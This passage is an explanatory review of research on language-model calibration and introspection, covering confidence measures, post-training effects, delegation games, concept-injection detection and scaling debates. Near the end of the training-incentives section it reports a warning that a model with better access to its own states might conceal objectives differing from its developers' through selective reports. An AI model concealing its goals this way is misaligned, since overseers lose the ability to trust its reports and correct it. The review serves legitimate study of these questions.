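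The other measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, and it depends on the question alone. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia test and measured the share that were right. They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict that share before answering. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. Larger models also did better on kinds of task not included in the training, but they were often poorly calibrated on them. After training on trivia alone, the largest model scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on a word-prediction task, where it had low confidence on nearly every question.

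### The effect of post-training on GPT-4

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. These models seemed very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Raising the temperature divides the logits by a larger number, which makes the probabilities less extreme. If a model is 95% sure of one of two options, the odds of 19 to 1 become 19^(1/2.5) ≈ 3.2 to 1, or about 76%. With two options, this adjustment doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. The training had therefore mostly exaggerated the models' confidence without removing the information it was based on.

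OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, the base model's probabilities for the four answer letters closely matched its accuracy. Post-training made the match significantly worse. The report treats post-training as a single step, so the comparison cannot show which stage was responsible.

GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models differ in more than size.

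### Newer comparisons of base models

When a model answers in its own words, its confidence can't be measured by the probability of a letter, because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters, and size made no significant difference.

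The researchers explain this by how pretraining works. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. It could predict text better by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer in those cases. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so the model should already have learned this shift if it is easy to learn. But to make the shift, the model must have some estimate of its own confidence before it writes the first word.

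To test this, researchers trained small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. The adapters did not need to know which answer was right. Calibration was good in the settings where the adapters could easily learn to predict the spread. Good calibration thus seems to go with information about what the model is about to say, though the model does not report it.

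Kadavath and colleagues found that model size affected calibration, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such effect. Small models may handle lettered options badly, which would lower their calibration on multiple-choice tests even if they have a good sense of what they know.

Larger models can also have lower calibration error just because they are more accurate. A model that is always 100% confident has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1 − accuracy, which is the highest an overconfident model can have at that accuracy. If a larger version is right 90% of the time instead of 60%, its ECE falls from 40% to 10%, although its confidence is as uninformative as before. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration among overconfident models, most of which were post-trained.

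### Which training stage does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral 7B trained with SFT and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated. DPO also gave the worst calibration of the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). However, DPO had enabled OLMo to distinguish injection trials from controls. These results are compatible because DPO can distort a model's confidence levels and still improve its ability to tell two kinds of trial apart.

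However, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, made open models overconfident on MMLU whichever dataset their developers had used. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts good calibration after SFT only on questions that resemble the training data, and MMLU's exam questions may not resemble that data.

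*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7%, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%, or 15.8% with the chat template added. (The way the increases add up suggests they are percentage points.) *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. Because the answer is the same in both cases, the extra confidence does not reflect better knowledge of whether it is right.

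A base model can help correct the distortion. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), recalibration with the base version of Gemma-3-12B reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.2% to 7.0%. Gemma has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so a model's calibration can improve greatly without the model gaining better access to its own states.

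The largest of these studies, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion about post-training. It tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. Within the Qwen3 family, post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than base models at every size. Both measures also generally improved with size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although the gains levelled off and the 8B model was already competitive.

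Part of the disagreement may come from how the study measured token probability. GPT-4's confidence was the probability of one letter, whereas Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response, including a short explanation:

confidence = exp( (1/n) · Σ log p(token) )

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, of which 99 have a probability of 0.99. If the probability of the remaining token, which gives the answer, drops from 0.99 to 0.5, the confidence drops only from 0.99 to 0.98. The measure therefore mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, and post-training could improve it without affecting the probability of the answer itself. Tao and colleagues also left out responses in the wrong format, which base models probably produce more often.

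The studies also disagree about reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. If 60% of the samples give the right answer on every question, accuracy is 100% and confidence is 60%. Tao and colleagues, who measured confidence in a single response, found that reasoning improved calibration and reduced the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. A model's confidence in one finished answer can become better calibrated even if the model would often reach a different answer on another attempt.

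### Stated confidence

A statement such as "I'm 80% sure" is a report of the model's confidence. Token probabilities are not reports, because the researcher reads them from the model's final layer and the model need not represent them in a form that it can describe. Post-training can change the model's statements of confidence without changing the probabilities of its answers.

Tao and colleagues compared three measures of a model's confidence: token probabilities, stated numbers, and hedging words such as "probably", which another model converted into a score. Hedging words gave the best calibration and the best AUROC overall. Small models had an unusually high AUROC on this measure, but because of bad formatting, not self-knowledge. They often ignored the instructions, and the judging model scored those responses as uncertain. Many of those responses were also wrong, so the small models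 appeared to separate right answers from wrong ones well.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Some developers now add a reward for calibration. One such method, which *CALIBER* (2026) describes, uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the model is right with probability p, its expected penalty is

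p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest when c = p. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.40 if it always claims certainty and 0.24 if it says 60%.

Such training can only reinforce outputs the model produces. If the model nearly always gives 95% as its confidence, it rarely produces a lower figure for the training to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore first uses supervised fine-tuning to change which confidence values the model tends to give.

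Training a model to state its confidence may draw on information the model already has. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model this way and read its activations at the point where it stated its confidence. The training mainly changed the late layers, and the model then stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong. The paper concludes that the signal was already present in the pretrained model and that training helped the model put it into words. If so, a newer model may state its confidence more accurately because its developer trained it to, even if its underlying signal is no better than an older model's.

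### Games that avoid self-report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or leaves it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. A model that can use its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

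Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions without a teammate. The main score is the correlation between answering a question correctly on that test and choosing to answer it in the game, after controlling for signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. Many of the models, all released since early 2024, scored above zero, and newer models generally did better. But no model scored above about 0.3 on any of the four question sets, and few succeeded on all of them.

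This score can rise for reasons other than better use of confidence. In stronger models, token probabilities better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and answers changed less between the test and the game. Ackerman therefore also measured how well a model's uncertainty on the earlier test, calculated from its token probabilities, predicted its decision to delegate. This second measure does not depend on how well the uncertainty tracks correctness. The best model reached nearly 0.5, and newer models again did better.

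Some of the most capable models did poorly. GPT-5 was very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and nearly all results for OpenAI models showed a bias towards answering. As in the injection test, a habit may keep a model from making much use of a useful signal. Claude Opus 4.1, which had done best in Lindsey's injection test, also did poorly, and its explanations for its decisions often contradicted one another. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

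The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and learns that its answer was wrong, which may not be true, but it does not see that answer. To follow the instruction to choose differently, it must work out what it would have said. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission":

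score = (change rate − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, it scores 0.5, roughly the best that any model achieved. Newer and larger models again tended to do better. But a model could also raise its score by guessing, choosing implausible options or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain.

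GPT-4o Mini is the small model of its generation, yet it passed checks that Grok 3 and Qwen3-235B failed. Ackerman takes this as a sign that particular kinds of post-training help develop the ability. Capability alone would not predict this pattern, but the three models that passed come from one developer and may share pretraining data as well as post-training methods. The checks required token probabilities, so they did not cover GPT-5 or the newer Claude models.

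### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

Good calibration alone does not meet the definition of introspection. P(True) is mainly a judgment about the world, since a model can judge whether "George Washington" is the right answer no matter who proposed it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge smaller models' answers more easily than larger models' answers, so this ability does not depend on the answer being the model's own.

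P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, comes closer to measuring introspection because it concerns the model's own knowledge. It also responds to new information. The largest model gave an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% after the researchers added an article on the subject to the prompt. But anyone who saw the article would have revised their estimate in the same way. A model could also learn that obscure questions are hard for everyone and predict its own failures from that, without using any information about its internal state.

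Kadavath and colleagues addressed this problem by training two 12B models, A and B, on different mixtures of text. They then looked at trivia questions that only one model could answer.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was 5 to 7 points more confident on the questions that it alone could answer, so P(IK) contains some information specific to the model. The researchers also trained each model to predict what the other knew. Both models predicted A's knowledge with an AUROC of 0.863, while B's knowledge was predicted with an AUROC of 0.872 by B and 0.846 by A. On average, the other model's improvement over chance was about 96% of the model's own. The two models shared an architecture and some of their training text, so less similar models might show a larger difference.

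This experiment tested only one model size, so it cannot show whether the model-specific part grows with size. The improvement in P(IK) from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters could come entirely from larger models being better at judging which questions are hard.

Ackerman's controls leave a similar gap. One control uses the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people could answer each question. Combined with the other signs of difficulty, this estimate often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's uncertainty did. But people and language models may find different questions hard. A stricter control would use other models' mistakes, much as Blandfort and Pawar controlled for general knowledge about AI assistants. All the models in Ackerman's study had taken the earlier test, so researchers could check whether each model's decisions to delegate match its own mistakes more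 closely than they match the mistakes of models with similar accuracy, and whether this difference grows with capability.

A model might still have learned in training that it is weak on certain topics. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the internal signal while keeping the question the same, and check whether the model's stated confidence or its decision to delegate changes with it.

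## Reasons to expect growth or stagnation in future models

Whether future models will report their internal states more accurately depends on what produces the ability in present ones. If the ability comes with general capability, it should keep growing as models improve, but if it depends on what developers reward, it could jump, stall or reverse from one release to the next. The way researchers score answers can also make a steady improvement look like a sudden rise.

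### Growth with general capability

Lindsey suggests that introspection may continue to develop as models improve, because the two most capable Claude models did best. IBM scientist Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, quoted in Brodsky's article for IBM, *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, offers a possible reason. Ramamurthy argues that richer internal representations give a model more structure for detecting that something is off.

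This doesn't explain why training would produce a mechanism that uses the structure. No model encounters concept injection in training, so Lindsey infers that the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose, and discusses several candidates.

Anomaly detection would explain the injection test most directly. Normal activations depend on the prompt, so the mechanism must be more sophisticated than a single MLP layer with one neuron for each direction it monitors, which would be enough if normal activations were always the same. Lindsey does not say what purpose the mechanism would serve. Perhaps misprints and abrupt changes of subject also produce unusual activations, and a model that detects them predicts the rest of the text better. That would fit the finding in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models often report an injection when only the prompt has pushed them towards a concept.

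Tracking how likely each word was is more clearly useful, because a run of improbable words makes further surprises likely, and the model can then spread its predictions more widely. It could recalculate a word's likelihood on reaching the word, or compare the word with its earlier prediction. Only the comparison draws on an earlier internal state, and Lindsey's prefill experiment suggests that Opus 4 and 4.1 use this method. An attention head could make the comparison by matching the word that appeared against a stored representation of the word the model was about to produce. After post-training, the same comparison would help a model detect words that a user has put into its reply.

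Lindsey's remaining candidate is the modelling of other minds. A model can predict more accurately what a character in a story will do if it represents what the character is thinking. If it can also put those thoughts into words, it can predict what the character will say about them. The assistant is another character whose words the model must produce, so the model might use the same ability to report the assistant's own thoughts.

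One objection to such explanations, raised in the LessWrong discussion *skepticism about introspection in llms*, is that models learn to predict text that other systems wrote, so introspection gives them no advantage. One participant argues that humans evolved to put their thinking into words so that others could learn from it. Another reply is that the internet is full of people introspecting, but those people are describing human states, and predicting their descriptions requires a good model of people. Lindsey's suggestion avoids the objection only if the representation of the assistant's thoughts also drives the assistant's answers.

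These explanations, even if all correct, predict different amounts of growth. Likelihood tracking helps with text prediction, so it should exist in base models and improve as they do. Prefill detection should depend more on how hard a developer trains against prefilling. None of the explanations gives a reason to expect models to report arbitrary internal states. David Cox of IBM, whom Brodsky also quotes, expects self-monitoring to develop only as far as it helps with the task a developer is training for. The capability argument therefore predicts better performance on some introspective tasks and little change on others.

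The evidence partly supports this argument. Larger models in the Llama series were better at locating injections, but among the other seven Claude models, the more capable ones did little better than the rest. Frontier models also showed no detectable gain in predicting their own behaviour, and OLMo's detection score rose from negative to positive between two checkpoints of the same size.

*Me, Myself, and π* concludes that introspective abilities emerge through standard training without explicit supervision. But its benchmark compares finished models, so it cannot show whether these abilities came from pretraining, as the capability argument would suggest, or from post-training.

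### Training incentives

Ordinary training does little to encourage a model to report its states accurately, because the scoring does not take those states into account. Pretraining compares a model's predictions with existing text, and preference training compares responses as text. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually rewards only the result. An accurate report therefore scores no higher than an equally plausible invention.

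A general preference for denial makes this worse. Suppose that raters compare each answer with its opposite and prefer the denial of an inner state 80% of the time, whatever is happening inside the model. A model that always denies wins 80% of the comparisons. Another model has something to report in 10% of cases, reports it then, and otherwise denies. It wins

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

Training will favour the first model, although its answers carry no information about its state.

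Developers can also train models to affirm inner states or to hedge about them. The incentive argument therefore predicts jumps and reversals between releases of similar capability, and large gains if a developer directly rewards accurate reports. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. Suppressing refusal raised Gemma's detection rate severalfold, and direct training took some models from under 10% to over 90%.

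The argument explains OLMo's results less well. OLMo's preference data did not reward accurate reports on internal states, yet preference training was enough for the model to begin distinguishing injection trials from controls. MeteoWeb's *I modelli di intelligenza artificiale avvertono quando qualcosa cambia dentro di loro* (2026), an Italian summary of Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), reports that Harvey Lederman is puzzled that models notice something that never happens to them in training. Incentives explain why a model makes or withholds a report better than they explain where its evidence comes from. Capability could determine the quality of that evidence, while post-training determines how much the answer depends on it.

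If incentives matter this much, a forecast has to consider what developers will want. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) gives a reason to train for accurate reports, because they could help people understand a model's reasoning and correct faults in its behaviour. In Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Lindsey said it is bad if one part of a model does something dangerous without another part knowing. But Lindsey's paper warns that a model with better access to its own states might recognise that its objectives differ from its developers' and conceal this through selective reports. Developers worried about concealment might therefore decide against such training.

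Training models to introspect is also difficult in practice, because developers can reward accurate reports only if they know the model's true internal state. They can know it when they inject the state themselves, but models trained this way may learn little beyond recognising injections.

### Sudden rises that come from the measure

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), following Wei and colleagues (2022), defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly once size or computation crosses a threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed many such cases in 2023. They argued, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that nonlinear or discontinuous measures make abilities seem to emerge, whereas linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change.

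*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the idea with a hidden score z that grows gradually with a model's size s, and a test that the model passes only if z exceeds a threshold τ:

z = a · log s + b  pass if z > τ

In the injection test, z could be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" on injection trials. Suppose that z = 4 · log₁₀ s − 9, where s is the number of parameters in billions, and that the model always gives the more likely answer, so τ = 0. Suppose also that this difference stays far below zero on control trials at every model size.

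| Parameters | Logit gap | Probability of "yes" | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −9 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 10 billion | −5 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 100 billion | −1 | 27% | 0% |
| 1,000 billion | +3 | 95% | 100% |

The gap grows by 4 at every step, but the detection rate stays at zero for the first three models and then jumps to 100%. A researcher could have predicted the jump from the first three gaps, even though the first three detection rates show no progress.

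Several replies argue that at least some jumps are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions during pretraining. They measured accuracy, Brier score and the probability the model assigned to the correct choice. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level.

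This reply is stronger than it may seem because, with four options, the probability of the right choice starts near 25%. A rise of 0.5 in the logit gap between the right choice and the others would lift it to about 35%, so steady progress would show early. In the injection test, the probability of "yes" can start near 0.01%, and the same rise would lift it only to 0.02%. Hidden progress is therefore more plausible in the injection test than in the exams Du and colleagues studied.

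*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that jumps persist in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also criticises a statistic that earlier work used to decide whether a jump is real. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing emergence by this statistic, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed for some real discontinuities.

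Chance can produce another apparent threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The models' results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error. If introspection behaves similarly, size may change only the probability that a training run produces it. If this probability were 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one, a researcher with one model of each size would see failure turn into success, with no reversal, 64% of the time. This would look like a threshold even though the probability rises steadily with size.

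Some introspection results look like effects of how introspection is measured. Llama's best scores rose sharply with size while its averages rose only a little, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection inside a model that denied any injection in its sampled answers. But the measurement argument explains only how a steady improvement can look sudden, not why the improvement happens, so it cannot predict whether the improvement will continue. The jump may also matter in practice even if it comes from a threshold, because internal evidence is of no use to a user if it never changes the model's answer.

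### What researchers expect

Researchers have mostly made conditional predictions. In October 2025, Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable in current models but wrote that it may continue to develop and that the trend deserves careful monitoring. In March 2026, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* predicted that introspective awareness "could be substantially amplified in future models". This prediction rests on changes that increased detection in existing models, so it fits the incentive argument better than the capability argument.

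Ramamurthy thinks awareness, in the technical sense of sensing a discrepancy, could grow with capability. Ramamurthy sees the next question as whether models show such behaviour in everyday tasks without deliberate interference, which would mean they are developing the ability on their own. Lindsey is more sceptical about claims of conscious experience and told Scientific American that, at present, a model asked about its experience is more likely than not making things up.

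Quanta Magazine reported on the field on 4 November 2026. According to MeteoWeb's summary, Jacob Andreas of MIT judges that further tests have not supported the simple hypothesis that models are aware of their own thoughts. Attempts to explain away the claim that models register interference have so far failed. This assessment covers current models and leaves open whether models will learn to describe what they register. None of these researchers gives a date or a probability for reliable introspection.

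### An experiment that would separate the arguments

Existing comparisons change too many things at once to show which arguments are right. A better experiment would start with at least five sizes of base model from one family, all pretrained on the same data. Researchers would give each size the same supervised fine-tuning, then use preference training to make three versions of it. One version would learn to deny inner states, another would learn to affirm them, and the third would learn from preference pairs that never mention them. Researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds, to avoid mistaking chance variation in one model for a threshold.

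Researchers would have to choose injection settings by the same rule for every model. They could inject at ten evenly spaced depths and adjust the strength at each until the injection changed the model's next-word probabilities by a fixed amount. They would choose the best depth using one set of concepts and test it on another, and also report the average result over all depths.

Elicitation must also match across models. Every model would get the same explanation of the experiment and its own vector, trained on the same number of examples. The researchers would test each model before and after adding the vector, compare detection at a false positive rate of 1%, and record the logit gaps as well as the answers.

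| Argument | Effect of size | Effect of post-training | Logit gaps and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Sensitivity rises in all three versions | Versions differ in threshold but little in sensitivity | No specific prediction |
| Incentives | Little change within each version | Large differences at every size | No specific prediction |
| Measure | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Gaps change steadily while detection rates jump |

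The measurement argument could be true alongside either of the others. The tests before and after adding the vector would show whether post-training had only hidden the ability. If it had, the differences between versions should mostly disappear once the vector is added.

Capability rises with size across a series of models, so researchers comparing sizes should include early checkpoints of the largest model, chosen to match the smaller models' pretraining loss. If models with equal loss detect injections equally well, size affects detection only through capability. Researchers should also repeat the preference training at several values of β, the setting that limits how far a model moves from its starting point. The value that worked best for OLMo failed for Gemma, so using one value for every model could favour some sizes.

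A smaller study is feasible with the six existing sizes of Qwen2.5 and the light preference training that worked for OLMo. It could show whether size still affects introspective ability when post-training is the same, but not how much results vary between pretraining runs.

The experiment would also make numerical forecasts possible. In the equal-spread model, a detection rate of 20% at 1% false positives corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, and a rate of 90% to about 3.6. If d′ rose by 1 with each tenfold increase in size, a language model would need to be about 130 times larger to go from 20% to 90%. If d′ rose by only 0.5, it would need to be more than 17,000 times larger, and reliable detection would have to come from better training.
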